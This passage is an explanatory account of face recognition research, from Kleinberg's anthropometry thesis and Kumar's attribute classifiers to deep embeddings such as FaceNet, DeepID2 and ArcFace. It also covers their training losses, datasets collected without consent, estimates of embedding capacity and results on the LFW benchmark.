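A larger experiment with real pictures, in Kleinberg's doctoral thesis *Facial anthropometry as an evidential tool in forensic image comparison* (2008), was less encouraging. It used 80 video images and 119 photographs, with 37 landmarks and 59 proportions on each face, and compared the full lists of proportions using several standard distance formulas. The conditions were as favorable as possible, with faces turned to the front, both pictures taken on the same day, and one operator placing the landmarks. Some pairs of different people still came out as similar as some pairs of the same person. Kleinberg concluded that the method might at best shorten a list of suspects when there was other evidence.

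Measurement error explains part of the overlap. In the thesis, Kleinberg estimated that placing the landmarks and taking the photographs together introduce an uncertainty of about 5%. Some proportions hardly vary more than that between people. The distance between the inner corners of the eyes, divided by the distance between the outer corners, had a standard deviation of about 0.025. The ratio is around 0.35 in most adults, so it varies by about 7%, some of which is measurement error.

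Kleinberg did not use Allen's method, so the thesis does not refute it. A better statistical treatment might have separated the faces more cleanly, but none could help much with real security footage, where the head is turned, the picture is blurred and the corner of an eye may cover several pixels.

### Checklists and forensic examiners

Kleinberg also tried describing faces in words instead of numbers. Each of the same 199 pictures was described using a checklist of 20 features, such as the shape of the chin or the density of the eyebrows, with a few set answers for each. A video image and a photograph of the same person matched on 11 features on average, with a range of 5 to 16. Images of two different people matched on about 7.

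The thesis gives counts for every feature, from which it is possible to work out how often the two descriptions agreed:

| Feature | Same person | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Eyebrow density | 74% | 40% |
| Shape of the face | 64% | 34% |
| How far the ears stick out | 44% | 24% |
| Eyebrow shape | 69% | 60% |
| Shape of the groove above the upper lip | 45% | 45% |

Dividing the first percentage by the second shows how strongly agreement on a feature points to a match. The best features in the table, such as eyebrow density, have a ratio of about 1.8, so agreement on one of them less than doubles the odds that two pictures show the same person. Eyebrow shape has a ratio of 1.1, because most people in the collection had similarly shaped eyebrows, and agreement on the groove above the lip is no evidence of a match. If the 20 features varied independently, about eight of the 118 wrong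 photographs would agree with a typical video image on 11 features or more.

The answers could also differ between images of the same person. The same nose could look pointed in a photograph and rounded in a slightly blurred video image, and in 63% of the video images the chin seemed to have no distinctive feature. Kleinberg thought a trained operator would do better comparing shapes and contours directly than sorting them into rigid categories.

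Forensic facial examiners learn to go through a face feature by feature, looking for similarities and differences between two images, according to the Royal Society's *Face Identification by Forensic Experts*. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), a body of practitioners that writes guidance for the field, publishes a list of features to examine. Examiners use the list to know where to look, then compare the features by eye, without assigning codes to them.

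Examiners who work this way can be very accurate. In a test of image pairs reported by UNSW (2018), where some of the researchers worked, trained examiners did better as a group than the other people tested. Individual scores ranged from about 50%, which is the level of guessing, to 100%. That spread is worrying because a court often hears from only one examiner. The best of four algorithms from 2015 to 2017 was as accurate as the best people.

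It is less clear that the feature list explains the examiners' advantage. In eye-tracking experiments, examiners did not look at faces differently from fingerprint analysts or untrained people, and a few high performers accounted for much of the examiners' advantage as a group. However, the analysts and the untrained people became more accurate when the researchers had them compare faces feature by feature. Training in facial anatomy has worked less well. Researchers tested four typical professional courses on 152 novices and 236 practitioners. Courses of an hour or half a day did not improve accuracy, although 93% of the trainees believed they had improved. A three-day course that taught the examiners' feature-by-feature method produced small and inconsistent gains.

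Some features help more than others. In *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy*, Towler, Keshwa and colleagues (2021) identified the features most useful to high-performing examiners, which were the ears and marks such as scars, freckles and blemishes. Novices told to concentrate on these features became more accurate. Ears and scars change little with expression, and a particular scar in a particular place is rare. Brunelli and Poggio measured neither, though both are easy to name, so the early systems did worse partly because their designers chose the wrong features. However, hair often hides the ears, and a mole can vanish in a small or blurred picture.

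### Traits such as "male" and "round jaw"

Before a computer could compare faces by traits that people can name, engineers had to teach it to recognize those traits. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, were the first to verify identity from such traits. They noticed that earlier systems made many mistakes that looked avoidable, such as confusing a man with a woman or a young person with an old one.

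The software first locates the face and its landmarks, aligns the face, and measures it in regions the researchers had marked out, such as the eyes, nose and mouth. In each region it can record colour, edge strength or the direction in which brightness changes, and store these as raw values, histograms or just an average and a spread. These low-level features are much like the hand-engineered descriptors of the time.

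The researchers then trained one classifier for each of 65 traits. For "round jaw", they collected at least 500 faces with round jaws and 500 without. The computer tested the low-level features one by one, kept the one that reduced errors most, and repeatedly added the next most helpful feature, up to a total of six. A support vector machine, a standard method that draws a boundary between two sets of examples, learned to separate the two groups using the chosen features. It gives a new face a score from about −1 (clearly no) to 1 (clearly yes). The 65 scores form the template.

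A last classifier compares two templates. For each trait, with score *a* in one photograph and *b* in the other, the software calculates two numbers:

|a − b| · g((a + b)/2)  and  a · b · g((a + b)/2)

where g is a bell curve that is highest at zero. Suppose two photographs score 0.9 and 0.7 for "male", and another two score 0.1 and −0.1. The difference is 0.2 in both cases. The product is 0.63 for the first pair, which agree, and −0.01 for the second, which fall on opposite sides of the boundary. The bell curve gives more weight to differences near zero, where the classifiers distinguish best. Another support vector machine takes all these numbers together, along with a few measures of pose and picture quality, and decides whether the two faces belong to the same person.

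Every entry in the template has a plain English label, but the score can't be traced to individual traits, because the final classifier weighs the whole list at once and the effect of "male" depends on the values of all the other traits. The labels are also less informative than they look. The "round jaw" classifier learned from photographs with and without that label, and its score may depend on anything in its six chosen features that happened to separate the two groups.

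Kumar and colleagues tested the system on 6,000 pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 everyday photographs of 5,749 people. The 65 traits gave the right answer for 83.62% of the pairs, with about a quarter fewer errors than the best earlier method. The averaged answers of ten people per pair were right 99.20% of the time, and 97.53% when people saw only a tight crop of the face. With the face blacked out and only the hair, clothes and background visible, people were still right 94.27% of the time, well ahead of a system that looked only at the face.

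### Why the traits fell short

The 65 traits were not independent of each other, did not stay the same from one photograph to the next and did not come out right every time. If traits met all three conditions, a short list could be enough to tell people apart. A yes-or-no trait that half of all people have would cut the number of candidates in half, so 13 such traits could give 8,192 people a different combination each.

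Many of the 65 features overlapped. "Male", "no beard", "goatee", "moustache" and "wearing lipstick" give much the same information about a face, and "teeth visible" is the opposite of "teeth not visible". At least 20 described the expression, the photograph or something the person was wearing, such as "smiling", "blurry" or "sunglasses". These cannot identify anyone, but they may help the final classifier weight the other scores.

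The traits that the software recognised most reliably were mostly of this changeable kind. The four best were "color photo", "frowning", "smiling" and "sunglasses", all at about 95%. Lasting traits of bone structure were among the worst, with "round face" at 74%, "oval face" at 70% and "round jaw" at 67%. Some lasting traits were exceptions, such as eyebrow thickness at 93%.

A classifier that is right 67% of the time is almost useless for verification, because it has to be right about two photographs. If its errors are independent, it gives the same answer for two photographs of one person with probability

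0.67² + 0.33² ≈ 0.56

If half of all people have round jaws, a classifier would give two strangers the same answer half the time, so agreement on "round jaw" raises the odds of a match by a factor of only 1.1. For a trait classified with 93% accuracy, the factor is about 1.7, and even a perfect classifier for an evenly split trait could only double the odds.

Some of the errors come from imprecise words. People disagree about where a round jaw ends and a square one begins, and "wavy hair" was the hardest trait, at 64% accuracy. Kumar and colleagues had three paid workers judge each photograph and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. That made the training examples cleaner but probably left out the borderline faces that would appear in use. The team collected over 125,000 labels for 65 traits in a month for less than $5,000, so money was not much of an obstacle. But each new trait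 needed another thousand or more examples and a definition that strangers could apply in the same way.

The experiment could not show how much of the error came from the traits themselves and how much from the 2009 classifiers that detected them. Each classifier used at most six low-level features, which had the same trouble with light and pose as other designs of the time. A much better "round jaw" detector might have raised overall accuracy considerably. But better detectors would not have made "smiling" useful for identifying people, and a list without ears or scars would still have left out some of the features examiners find most useful.

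Kumar and colleagues also recognized that many cues to identity cannot be put into words, or at least not briefly. They therefore built a second set of classifiers, called similes, that describe a face by its resemblance to other people's. One might respond to a mouth like a certain reference person's, and another to eyes like someone else's. For each of 60 reference people, the researchers trained classifiers on eight regions of the face with six types of low-level feature. Training required only photographs of the reference person, up to 600 of them, and photographs of other people, so nobody had to describe what was distinctive about that person's mouth or eyes.

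The similes scored 84.14%, about the same as the 65 traits with plain English names, and the two together scored 85.29%. The only labels the similes needed were people's identities. But a simile such as "a mouth like reference person 12's" is an incomplete description, since one can look at the reference person's photographs but cannot tell which aspect of the mouth the classifier responds to.

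## How a deep network learns to represent faces

The simile classifiers of Kumar and colleagues learned only from people's identities, but engineers had written the formulas that extracted the colours, edges and textures the classifiers used as input. A deep network learns this extraction from the identities too.

### Early networks for faces

Most face recognition systems of the past decade use convolutional networks. *Deep learning and face recognition* (Balaban, 2015) traces these networks to Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron of 1980. In the late 1990s, Yann LeCun used an improved version to read handwritten digits, and other researchers tried similar networks on faces at about the same time. In 2005, Sumit Chopra, Raia Hadsell and LeCun trained a network on pairs of photographs labelled only as the same person or different people. Training moved the outputs for one person's photographs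 closer together and pushed the outputs for different people apart. Google's FaceNet, published in 2015, has nearly the same training goal.

The early networks mainly lacked photographs and computing power. According to Balaban, the first hand-engineered methods used data sets of about 1,000 pictures taken in laboratories, while the first successful deep networks for faces used about a million. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on one computer with two graphics processors, and it recognised objects far better than hand-engineered features did. Facebook applied the approach to faces in DeepFace two years later.

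### From pixels to 128 numbers

A convolutional network starts by applying a small grid of weights, called a filter, at regular steps across the picture, the same way engineers applied Gabor wavelets. This produces a map of where the filter responds. Engineers chose the weights of Gabor wavelets, but a network's weights start as random numbers and training changes them.

The computer then replaces every negative response with zero. At some stages it also keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the map and makes small shifts in the face's position matter less. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps rather than to the picture.

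Depth would be useless without a step like replacing negative numbers with zero. A weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum, so a hundred layers could do no more than one, and each pixel would have a fixed weight, as in Fisherfaces. Because this step can switch responses off, the effect of one pixel depends on the values of the others.

*FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) lists the layers of one network, and the table shows its main stages. The last column, calculated from the filter sizes, gives the patch of the picture that can affect each number in a stage's output.

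| Stage | Output | Patch behind each number |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 220 × 220 pixels in 3 colours | 1 pixel |
| First main convolution | 64 maps of 110 × 110 | 7 × 7 pixels |
| Second | 192 maps of 55 × 55 | 19 × 19 pixels |
| Third | 384 maps of 28 × 28 | 43 × 43 pixels |
| Sixth and last | 256 maps of 14 × 14 | 155 × 155 pixels |
| Embedding | 128 numbers | whole picture |

A local binary pattern code depends on nine pixels, which can be identical at the edge of a shadow and the edge of a nostril. A number from the network's third stage depends on 1,849 pixels, so it can reflect whether there is a nose around the edge. The network can therefore respond differently to the same nine pixels in different surroundings, but whether it does depends on training.

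Up to the last convolution, each number the network computes corresponds to a particular area of the face, though a large one. A final pooling step then shrinks the output to 256 maps of 7 × 7, or 12,544 numbers. The next layer computes each of its outputs from all of these numbers, so its outputs no longer correspond to particular parts of the face. That layer and the two after it contain about 137 million of the network's 140 million weights. They reduce the face to 128 numbers, which the network scales to form a vector of length one.

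A second FaceNet network was about as accurate as the first with only 7.5 million weights, mostly because it averages each map into a single number instead of using the huge mixing layer. DeepFace has separate filters for each place on the face, which makes sense only if careful alignment puts the eyes and mouth at the same pixels every time. FaceNet needs only a tight crop around the face. The network in Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), *ArcFace*, takes a crop of 112 × 112 pixels, aligned using five facial points, and returns 512 numbers. It has up to 100 layers, with shortcuts that add each block's input to its output, which makes such deep networks easier to train.

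### How labels decide which differences matter

During training, the computer takes a batch of photographs, about 1,800 in most of the FaceNet experiments, and calculates their embeddings. A formula called the loss measures how badly the embeddings fit the identity labels. The computer works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats the process with another batch. FaceNet's training took 1,000 to 2,000 hours on a cluster of computers.

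If someone's embedding differs between a smiling photograph and a serious one, the loss rises, and training weakens the responses that caused the difference unless they also help to tell this person from others. Over thousands of people, the network comes to rely on differences that are larger between people than between photographs of one person, even though the loss contains no term for eyes, noses or lighting. Fisherfaces was designed for the same purpose but could adjust only one layer of pixel weights. Schroff and colleagues rely on a large set of labelled faces, instead of engineered features, to make the embedding insensitive to pose and lighting.

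The network can only learn to ignore variation that appears in its training photographs. If a person wears glasses in every training picture, nothing in the labels shows that the same person can appear without them. Wrong labels train the network to treat two people as one or one person as two.

### Training losses

The simplest loss comes from classification. During training, an extra layer on top of the embedding x holds one list of weights Wⱼ for each person in the training set. The product Wⱼ·x is that person's score, zⱼ. The computer converts the scores into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the right person, t:

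loss = −log [ exp(zₜ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) ]

The training loss is about 0.1 when the network gives the right person a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 when it gives them 0.01. After training, the developers discard the extra layer that produces these probabilities, because the system will have to recognise different people from those in the training set. They rely on the embedding being useful for these new people too.

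In *Deep Learning Face Representation by Joint Identification-Verification*, Sun, Wang and Tang (2014) varied the number of people a network was trained to classify from 32 to 8,192, and concluded that a large number was key to learning good features. A network can tell 32 people apart using only a few differences between their faces, and those differences may be useless for distinguishing anyone else.

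Classification has a weakness for verification. It only has to put each photograph on the right side of the boundaries between people, so two photographs of one person can have quite different embeddings and still get the same name. Sun and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss of their system, DeepID2, which compares the embeddings f and g of two photographs:

same person: ½ ‖f − g‖²

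different people: ½ max(0, m − ‖f − g‖)²

Here ‖f − g‖ is the straight-line distance between the embeddings. Any distance between photographs of one person adds to the loss, while photographs of different people add to it only if they are closer than a margin m. With classification alone, a simple distance between embeddings gave the right answer for 86.4% of test pairs. Adding both halves of the new term raised this to 95.0%. Adding only the half that pulls one person's photographs together raised it to 94.4%, and adding only the half that pushes different people apart did not improve accuracy (86.2%).

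When Joint Bayesian replaced a simple distance for comparing embeddings, the pairwise term helped much less, raising accuracy from 92.7% to 95.1%. Joint Bayesian can discount some of the variation within a person after the network has finished, so part of the gain with a simple distance came from reducing that variation earlier. With the pairwise term alone and no classification, the embeddings of different people also collapsed towards each other, and performance fell sharply.

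DeepID2 still used much of the older face-recognition pipeline. Separate networks processed 25 patches of the face, and each produced 160 numbers. Principal component analysis then compressed all 4,000 numbers to 180, which a Joint Bayesian model used to compare faces. Before that compression, one could at least tell which patch each number came from.

FaceNet dispensed with both classification and the separate comparison model. Its loss uses triplets, each with an anchor photograph A, another photograph P of the same person, and a photograph N of someone else:

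loss = max(0, ‖A − P‖² − ‖A − N‖² + 0.2)

If the squared distance is 0.5 to a photograph of the same person and 0.6 to one of another person, the loss is 0.1, even though the same person is already closer. Once the other person is at 0.7 or further, the loss is zero and the triplet no longer affects training. The loss directly trains the distance that the system will use. It also avoids the need for a very large classification layer. Google had photographs of about 8 million people, and a layer with 128 weights for each would have had about a billion weights, seven times as many as the rest of the network.

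Triplets are difficult to choose. Most random triplets already satisfy the condition, so they contribute nothing to training. The hardest often contain mislabelled or poor photographs, and training on very hard triplets too early can make the network give every face the same embedding. Schroff and colleagues used triplets in which the stranger's photograph was further away than the matching one, but by less than the margin.

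ArcFace returned to classification and built the margin into it. Deng and colleagues scale both the embedding and each person's weights to length one, so a score depends only on the angle θ between them. The weights Wⱼ then act as a centre for person j. The computer multiplies the cosine of each angle by 64, but first adds a margin of 0.5 radians, about 28.6 degrees, to the angle for the right person:

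score of the right person = 64 · cos(θₜ + 0.5)

score of anyone else = 64 · cos(θⱼ)

Suppose a photograph lies 60 degrees from its own person's centre and 75 degrees from the nearest rival's. Without the margin, the correct person scores 64 × cos 60° = 32 and the rival scores 64 × cos 75° = 16.6. With a gap this wide, and if this is the only serious rival, the loss is about 0.0000002, so the photograph has practically no effect on the weights.

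With the margin, the right person's score falls to 64 × cos 88.6°, or about 1.5, far below the rival's 16.6, and the loss jumps to about 15. Training therefore continues to pull the photograph towards the right person's centre. If the rival stays at 75 degrees, the two scores are equal when the photograph is 46.4 degrees from the right person's centre, and at 40 degrees the loss has fallen to about 0.001. The margin is used only during training. Afterwards, the system compares two photographs by the plain cosine of the angle between their embeddings.

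Deng and colleagues trained one network with the margin and one without, on the same photographs, then tested both on people who were not in those photographs. The margin reduced the average angle between a photograph and its person's centre from 34 to 28 degrees. The average angle to the nearest other person rose only from 65.6 to 66.6 degrees. As in the DeepID2 experiment, most of the improvement for people outside the training set came from making photographs of the same person more alike, which was the harder part of the problem for earlier methods too.

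### Training photographs and consent

Training with these losses requires many labelled photographs of many people. Between 2014 and 2021, the most widely used public datasets grew from about half a million photographs to 42 million, and companies held larger private ones.

| Training set | Photographs | People | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 0.5 million | 10,575 | public |
| VGGFace2 | 3.3 million | 9,100 | public, later withdrawn |
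| Facebook's set for DeepFace | 4.4 million | 4,030 | private |
| MS1MV2, cleaned from MS-Celeb-1M | 5.8 million | 85,000 | public; original withdrawn |
| WebFace42M | 42 million | about 2 million | public |
| Google's set for FaceNet | 100 to 200 million | about 8 million | private |

Schroff and colleagues tested how the number of training photographs affected accuracy by training a smaller network for 700 hours on sets of different sizes. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the network accepted 76.3% of genuine pairs after training on 2.6 million photographs and 85.1% after 26 million. Doubling the set to 52 million made no difference, and 260 million raised the figure only to 86.2%. The first tenfold increase helped most in this test, though a larger network might have benefited more from the extra photographs.

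Clean labels matter as well as the amount of data. To make MS1MV2, Deng and colleagues used software and human annotators to correct MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset Microsoft published in 2016. They chose annotators familiar with the ethnicity of the faces, because borderline cases are harder to judge when the ethnicity is unfamiliar.

Such sets are large because their makers did not ask for permission. They typically took lists of famous people and downloaded pictures that search engines returned for each name. MS-Celeb-1M contained about 10 million photographs of some 100,000 people, and its definition of a celebrity was broad enough to include journalists, academics and critics of surveillance. Microsoft took it offline in 2019, after the Financial Times reported on it. The University of Oxford group that made VGGFace2 also stopped distributing that dataset.

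Microsoft's withdrawal of its dataset had little effect, because Deng and colleagues had already released a cleaned version, other researchers had copies, and networks trained on the photographs kept working. WebFace42M came out two years later. Its makers began with 260 million web images of 4 million people and used software to discard images that seemed mislabelled.

Hand-engineered descriptors needed far less face data. Ojala and colleagues designed the local binary pattern formula for textures, without any photographs of faces. Even Joint Bayesian, which did need labelled faces, used fewer than 100,000 in its best-known version. Learning features from data therefore had a drawback for the people in the data, unrelated to how easy the features are to interpret.

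Many researchers have tried training on computer-generated faces instead. This helps only if those faces do not belong to real people. Ji, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Non-Colliding Biometric Identities for Digital Entities* that several popular generators start from the embeddings of real people and produce more pictures of them. Others create new faces, but a face recognition network still matches a noticeable share of them to real people.

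### How many dimensions an embedding uses

The numbers in an embedding do not vary independently. Ji and colleagues took an ArcFace network, calculated an average embedding for each of 360,232 people and applied principal component analysis to the averages. Half of the variation between people lay along 93 directions, 95% along 269 and 99% along 306. The remaining 206 of the 512 directions accounted for only about 1%.

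*On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (Gong, Boddeti and Jain, 2018) gave much smaller estimates, based on counting the neighbours within a given distance of a point. Doubling that distance doubles the number of neighbours if the points lie along a line, quadruples it if they lie on a surface, and multiplies it by 2ᵐ in m dimensions. The researchers measured distance along chains of neighbouring embeddings, so that the path followed any curves in the data. They estimated 12 dimensions for the 128-number embeddings of a FaceNet network and 16 for the 512-number embeddings of SphereFace, a forerunner of ArcFace.

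Both kinds of estimate can be right. A coiled wire has one dimension along its length but extends in three directions, and principal component analysis would count all three. Gong and colleagues checked their estimate by training another network to compress SphereFace embeddings to 16 numbers. On one difficult test, the share of genuine pairs accepted at a false match rate of 0.1% fell from 71.3% to 59.8%. The test cannot show whether 16 numbers are too few or the compression was imperfect.

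### How many people an embedding can separate

*On the Capacity of Face Representation*, by Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2017), was the first practical attempt to estimate how many people a deep embedding can tell apart. They treated the embeddings of all faces as filling a large ellipsoid and those of one person as filling a small one. The capacity is at most the ratio of the volumes:

C ≤ V(everyone) / V(one person)

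A stricter false match rate requires a larger ellipsoid around each person, so fewer people fit. On unconstrained photographs and video frames, the estimated capacity of SphereFace was 84,000 people at a false match rate of 1% and 3,600 at 0.1%. For a public version of FaceNet, the estimates at the same rates were 27,000 and 2,200. At 0.001%, the paper gives the FaceNet estimate as 16, 63 and 70 in different places. The same method produced an estimate of about one person for eigenfaces.

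These figures depend heavily on who counts as a typical person. Gong and colleagues used the person whose photographs varied most. With the median person instead, FaceNet's capacity at a false match rate of 1% rises from 27,000 to 500 million. The method also assumes that both clouds of embeddings are bell-shaped. Even as upper limits, the strict estimates are of little use for judging current systems. Kim and colleagues cite a system that, with much better photographs, missed the right person in 0.13% of searches through a gallery of 12.4 million.

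Embeddings of length one lie on a sphere, and later researchers worked directly with that sphere. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022), a study of artificial faces meant to match many people at once, defines capacity as the largest number of evenly spread points that stay further apart than the matching threshold. In *On the Biometric Capacity of Generative Face Models* (2023), Boddeti, Sreekumar and Ross used the ratio of two caps on the sphere, one for all of a face generator's output and one for a single identity, to estimate how many different people the generator can produce.

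Ji and colleagues obtained the largest estimate. People can be placed on the sphere one at a time, always where no existing person would match them, until no free place is left. Every point is then within matching range of someone, so the caps around the people cover the whole sphere. If each cap covers a share μ of it, there must be at least 1/μ people. For a sphere with 269 dimensions and a cosine threshold of 0.391, μ is 1.35 × 10⁻¹¹, which gives about 74 billion people. At a threshold of 0.319, the figure drops to 24 million.

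Ji and colleagues describe this as a scale for their model, not a rigorous bound. If faces were spread evenly over such a sphere, two strangers would match about once in 74 billion pairs, but on the photographs used to set the threshold, strangers matched about once in 50,000 pairs. Real faces crowd together in some regions, and photographs of each person scatter around an average, while the calculation treats each person as a single point.

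The scatter of each person's photographs limits how many people a system can be guaranteed to tell apart. Razeghi (2026), in *On the Capacity of Distinguishable Synthetic Identity Generation under Face Verification*, calculated how far apart two people must be to rule out any false match. If all of a person's photographs lie within an angle ρ of that person's centre, two centres must be at least the threshold angle plus 2ρ apart. With a threshold of 66 degrees and a ρ of 30 degrees, they must be at least 126 degrees apart. But no three directions can all be more than 120 degrees from each other, in any number of dimensions, so the guarantee could cover only two people. Real systems can distinguish many more because photographs of different people rarely scatter directly towards each other.

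Razeghi also replaced the guarantee with a practical test on 200 computer-rendered people. Each person's pictures had to match each other at least 95% of the time, and each pair of different people had to be told apart at least 95% of the time. The best of three networks met the first condition for only 70 people, and 58 of those could all be told apart from each other. Most failures therefore came from pictures of the same person that did not match. When Razeghi projected the same 512-number embeddings down to 128 numbers, only 12 people passed. The network had not been trained for that length, and the FaceNet team had found no significant difference between networks trained to produce 64, 128, 256 or 512 numbers. The figure of 58 comes from one sample of rendered faces, which may look unlike the photographs the networks were trained on, so it does not estimate how many real people a system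 can handle.

### Why the components have no stated meaning

The final step compares two embeddings of length one by their cosine score, which is the same sum of products as in the simplest version of DeepFace. An examiner could print all 512 terms and see that component 17, say, added 0.02 to the score, but component 17 has no definition, unlike an entry in a texture histogram.

Training doesn't push any single component of an embedding to measure anything in particular. For example, the score for the two-number embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) is the sum of the products of their matching components, 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, with both components contributing equally. Rotating every embedding in the system by 45 degrees turns these two into (−0.14, 0.99) and (0.14, 0.99), and their score is −0.02 + 0.98 = 0.96. The rotation leaves every score in the system unchanged, but almost all of this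 match now seems to come from the second component.

The triplet loss depends only on distances between embeddings, and the ArcFace loss depends only on angles between embeddings and centres, so rotating all the embeddings and centres together changes neither loss. A network in which one component measured the width of the nose would therefore have exactly the same loss as one whose embeddings were rotated so that this information was spread over all 512 components.

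In some networks, the components of the face representation are more than arbitrary axes. ArcFace's last layer rescales each component separately, so rotating the representation would change the training process. DeepID2's last layer replaces negative numbers with zero, and a rotation would generally reintroduce them. Single components in such networks may come to respond to something recognisable, but experiments after training are needed to show whether they do. Researchers have also used methods such as sparse autoencoders to look for directions more meaningful than the network's own components.

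Two networks trained separately on the same photographs usually produce embeddings whose components do not correspond, so comparing an embedding from one with an embedding from the other gives a meaningless score. An operator who installs a better network therefore normally has to reprocess every enrolled photograph. Schroff and colleagues avoided this by mixing embeddings from an old network into the triplets that trained a new one. Embeddings from the two networks could then be compared, and these mixed comparisons were more accurate than comparisons using the old network alone.

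## What the benchmark record shows

During the transition from hand-engineered descriptors to embeddings, researchers tested both on the same public benchmarks, so the results show fairly precisely when the change happened. Researchers most often quoted results on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), the collection of everyday photographs that Kumar and colleagues had used for their 65 traits.

### Labeled Faces in the Wild

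LFW has 6,000 test pairs, half showing the same person and half showing different people, so guessing is right 50% of the time. Developers choose a threshold on nine tenths of the pairs, test on the remaining tenth, and repeat until they have tested every pair. *Surpassing Human-Level Face Verification Performance on LFW with GaussianFace* (Lu and Tang, 2014) puts the starting point in 2007 at 60.02%, the score of eigenfaces. Most people in LFW have only one photograph, which is too little to learn from, so the leading systems all trained on outside collections.

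| System | Year | Features | Correct | Wrong pairs out of 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-dimensional LBP | 2013 | hand-engineered | 95.17% | 290 |
| Transfer-learning Joint Bayesian | 2013 | hand-engineered | 96.33% | 220 |
| DeepFace | 2014 | deep networks | 97.35% | 159 |
| GaussianFace | 2014 | hand-engineered | 98.52% | 89 |
| DeepID2 | 2014 | deep networks | 99.15% | 51 |
| DeepID2+ | 2014 | deep networks | 99.47% | 32 |
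| FaceNet | 2015 | deep network | 99.63% | 22 |

Sun and colleagues collected the first six scores, and Schroff and colleagues reported FaceNet's. The second system fits Joint Bayesian to a large outside collection, then adapts it with a smaller set of data that resembles the test. The percentages understate the progress, because the rise from 95.17% to 99.47% cut the number of wrong pairs from 290 to 32 in about two years.

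### The hand-engineered system that beat DeepFace

GaussianFace made 70 fewer errors than DeepFace without using a deep network. It aligns each face by five landmarks, divides it into about 3,000 overlapping patches of 25 by 25 pixels, and computes texture descriptors called local binary patterns at several scales in each patch. The later steps are learned using Gaussian processes, a statistical method that makes predictions about a new pair of faces based on how closely it resembles the training pairs. One model turns the texture descriptors into new features, and a second determines whether the faces match.

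Lu and Tang trained on 40,000 pairs from each of four outside collections. One contained laboratory photographs from 15 viewpoints under 19 kinds of lighting, another had portraits of people aged 16 to 77, and the other two came from the web. With no outside data, the first model alone scored 89.33%. The score rose with each collection they added and reached 97.79% with all four.

The choice of model mattered as much as the data. In another experiment, Lu and Tang gave several classifiers the same similarities between patches. With all four collections, a support vector machine scored 87.31% and their Gaussian process scored 93.73%. Local binary patterns therefore held more information about identity than simpler models had extracted. For an examiner, though, GaussianFace was no easier to interpret than a deep network. Its inputs have exact definitions, but its score depends on resemblance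 to thousands of training pairs and cannot be divided into contributions from the eyes, nose and mouth.

GaussianFace's lead over DeepFace is also uncertain. The standard error is 0.66 percentage points (about 40 pairs) for GaussianFace's score and 0.25 points (15 pairs) for DeepFace's, so the lead of 70 pairs is less than two standard errors of the difference.

The record lasted about two months, from April to June 2014. A Gaussian process needs a table with an entry for every two training examples. Each example was a pair of photographs, and 160,000 of them would require 25.6 billion entries, so Lu and Tang approximated the table using a small number of representative examples. A deep network learns from one batch of photographs at a time, so its developers could keep adding data. This probably helps explain why deep networks set the records that followed.

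### Claims of human-level accuracy

Lu and Tang's title refers to the 97.53% that people scored when they saw only a tight crop of each face. GaussianFace got 59 more pairs right than people did, a difference of about one and a half standard errors. Two months later, Sun and colleagues compared DeepID2's 99.15% with the 99.20% that people scored when they saw the whole photograph. DeepID2 got 51 pairs wrong, and people got 48 wrong.

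The people in these comparisons had several advantages. Those who saw the whole photograph could use hair, clothes and background, and each score averaged the answers of ten people. LFW consists of public figures, so some volunteers probably recognised a few of them, and familiar faces are much easier to match. Equalling human scores under those conditions was an achievement for software that was given only the face.

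The task was easy, though. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, point out that LFW scores reflect one-to-one comparison at very high false match rates. FaceNet made 22 errors on LFW. It rejected 13 genuine pairs, which leaves about nine pairs of strangers that it accepted. Nine of 3,000 stranger pairs is a false match rate of 0.3%. At that threshold, a search through 1.6 million strangers would return about 4,800 of them as matches. LFW has too few pairs of strangers to measure the rates that large searches require, such as one in a million.

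By 2015, LFW also no longer distinguished well between good systems. FaceNet correctly rejected five of the 13 pairs counted as its false rejections, because LFW had mislabelled them as genuine. Kim and colleagues describe LFW as close to saturation and quote 99.83% for a large modern network and 99.55% for a network sixty times smaller that can run on a phone. The difference is about 17 pairs, only slightly more than the number of disputed labels.

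### Searching a gallery

In a search, the right person's photograph has to outscore every stranger's. If each of the 1,000 strangers in a gallery independently has a one in 2,000 chance of outscoring the right person, the right person comes first in about 61% of searches. If better software cuts that chance to one in 20,000, the figure rises to 95%. A verification test with 3,000 pairs of strangers would barely show the improvement, because it would produce one or two such errors before the change and probably none after it.

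Sun and colleagues reported search results on LFW photographs for DeepID2+ and several other systems. The last column of the table gives results when some of the people searched for are not in the gallery. In that test, a search succeeds only if the right person ranks first and scores above a threshold set so that 1% of searches for absent people return a match.

| System | Right person first | Right person first and above threshold |
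|---|---|---|
| One commercial system | 56.7% | 25% |
| Two commercial systems combined | 66.5% | 35% |
| DeepFace | 64.9% | 44.5% |
| Web-Scale Training, Facebook's successor to DeepFace | 82.5% | 61.9% |
| DeepID2+ | 95.0% | 80.7% |

DeepFace trailed DeepID2+ by about two percentage points on verification pairs and by 30 points in searches. It ranked the right person first slightly less often than the two commercial systems combined, although it did better than they did when matches had to clear a threshold. DeepFace made five times as many errors as DeepID2+ on pairs and seven times as many in searches, so the relative gap in errors grew less.

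The makers of the commercial systems did not publish their methods. The systems' results show how well the products on sale performed, but not the best that hand-engineered features could do.

### NIST's trials

NIST has tested commercial software for longer, using photographs that developers cannot see or train on. Progress was slow just before deep networks arrived. According to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 30% more accurate now than in 2010*, NIST's 2014 report covered algorithms from 16 organisations. The Japanese company NEC achieved the 30% improvement, while the other active developers had cut their error rates by only about 10% in three years.

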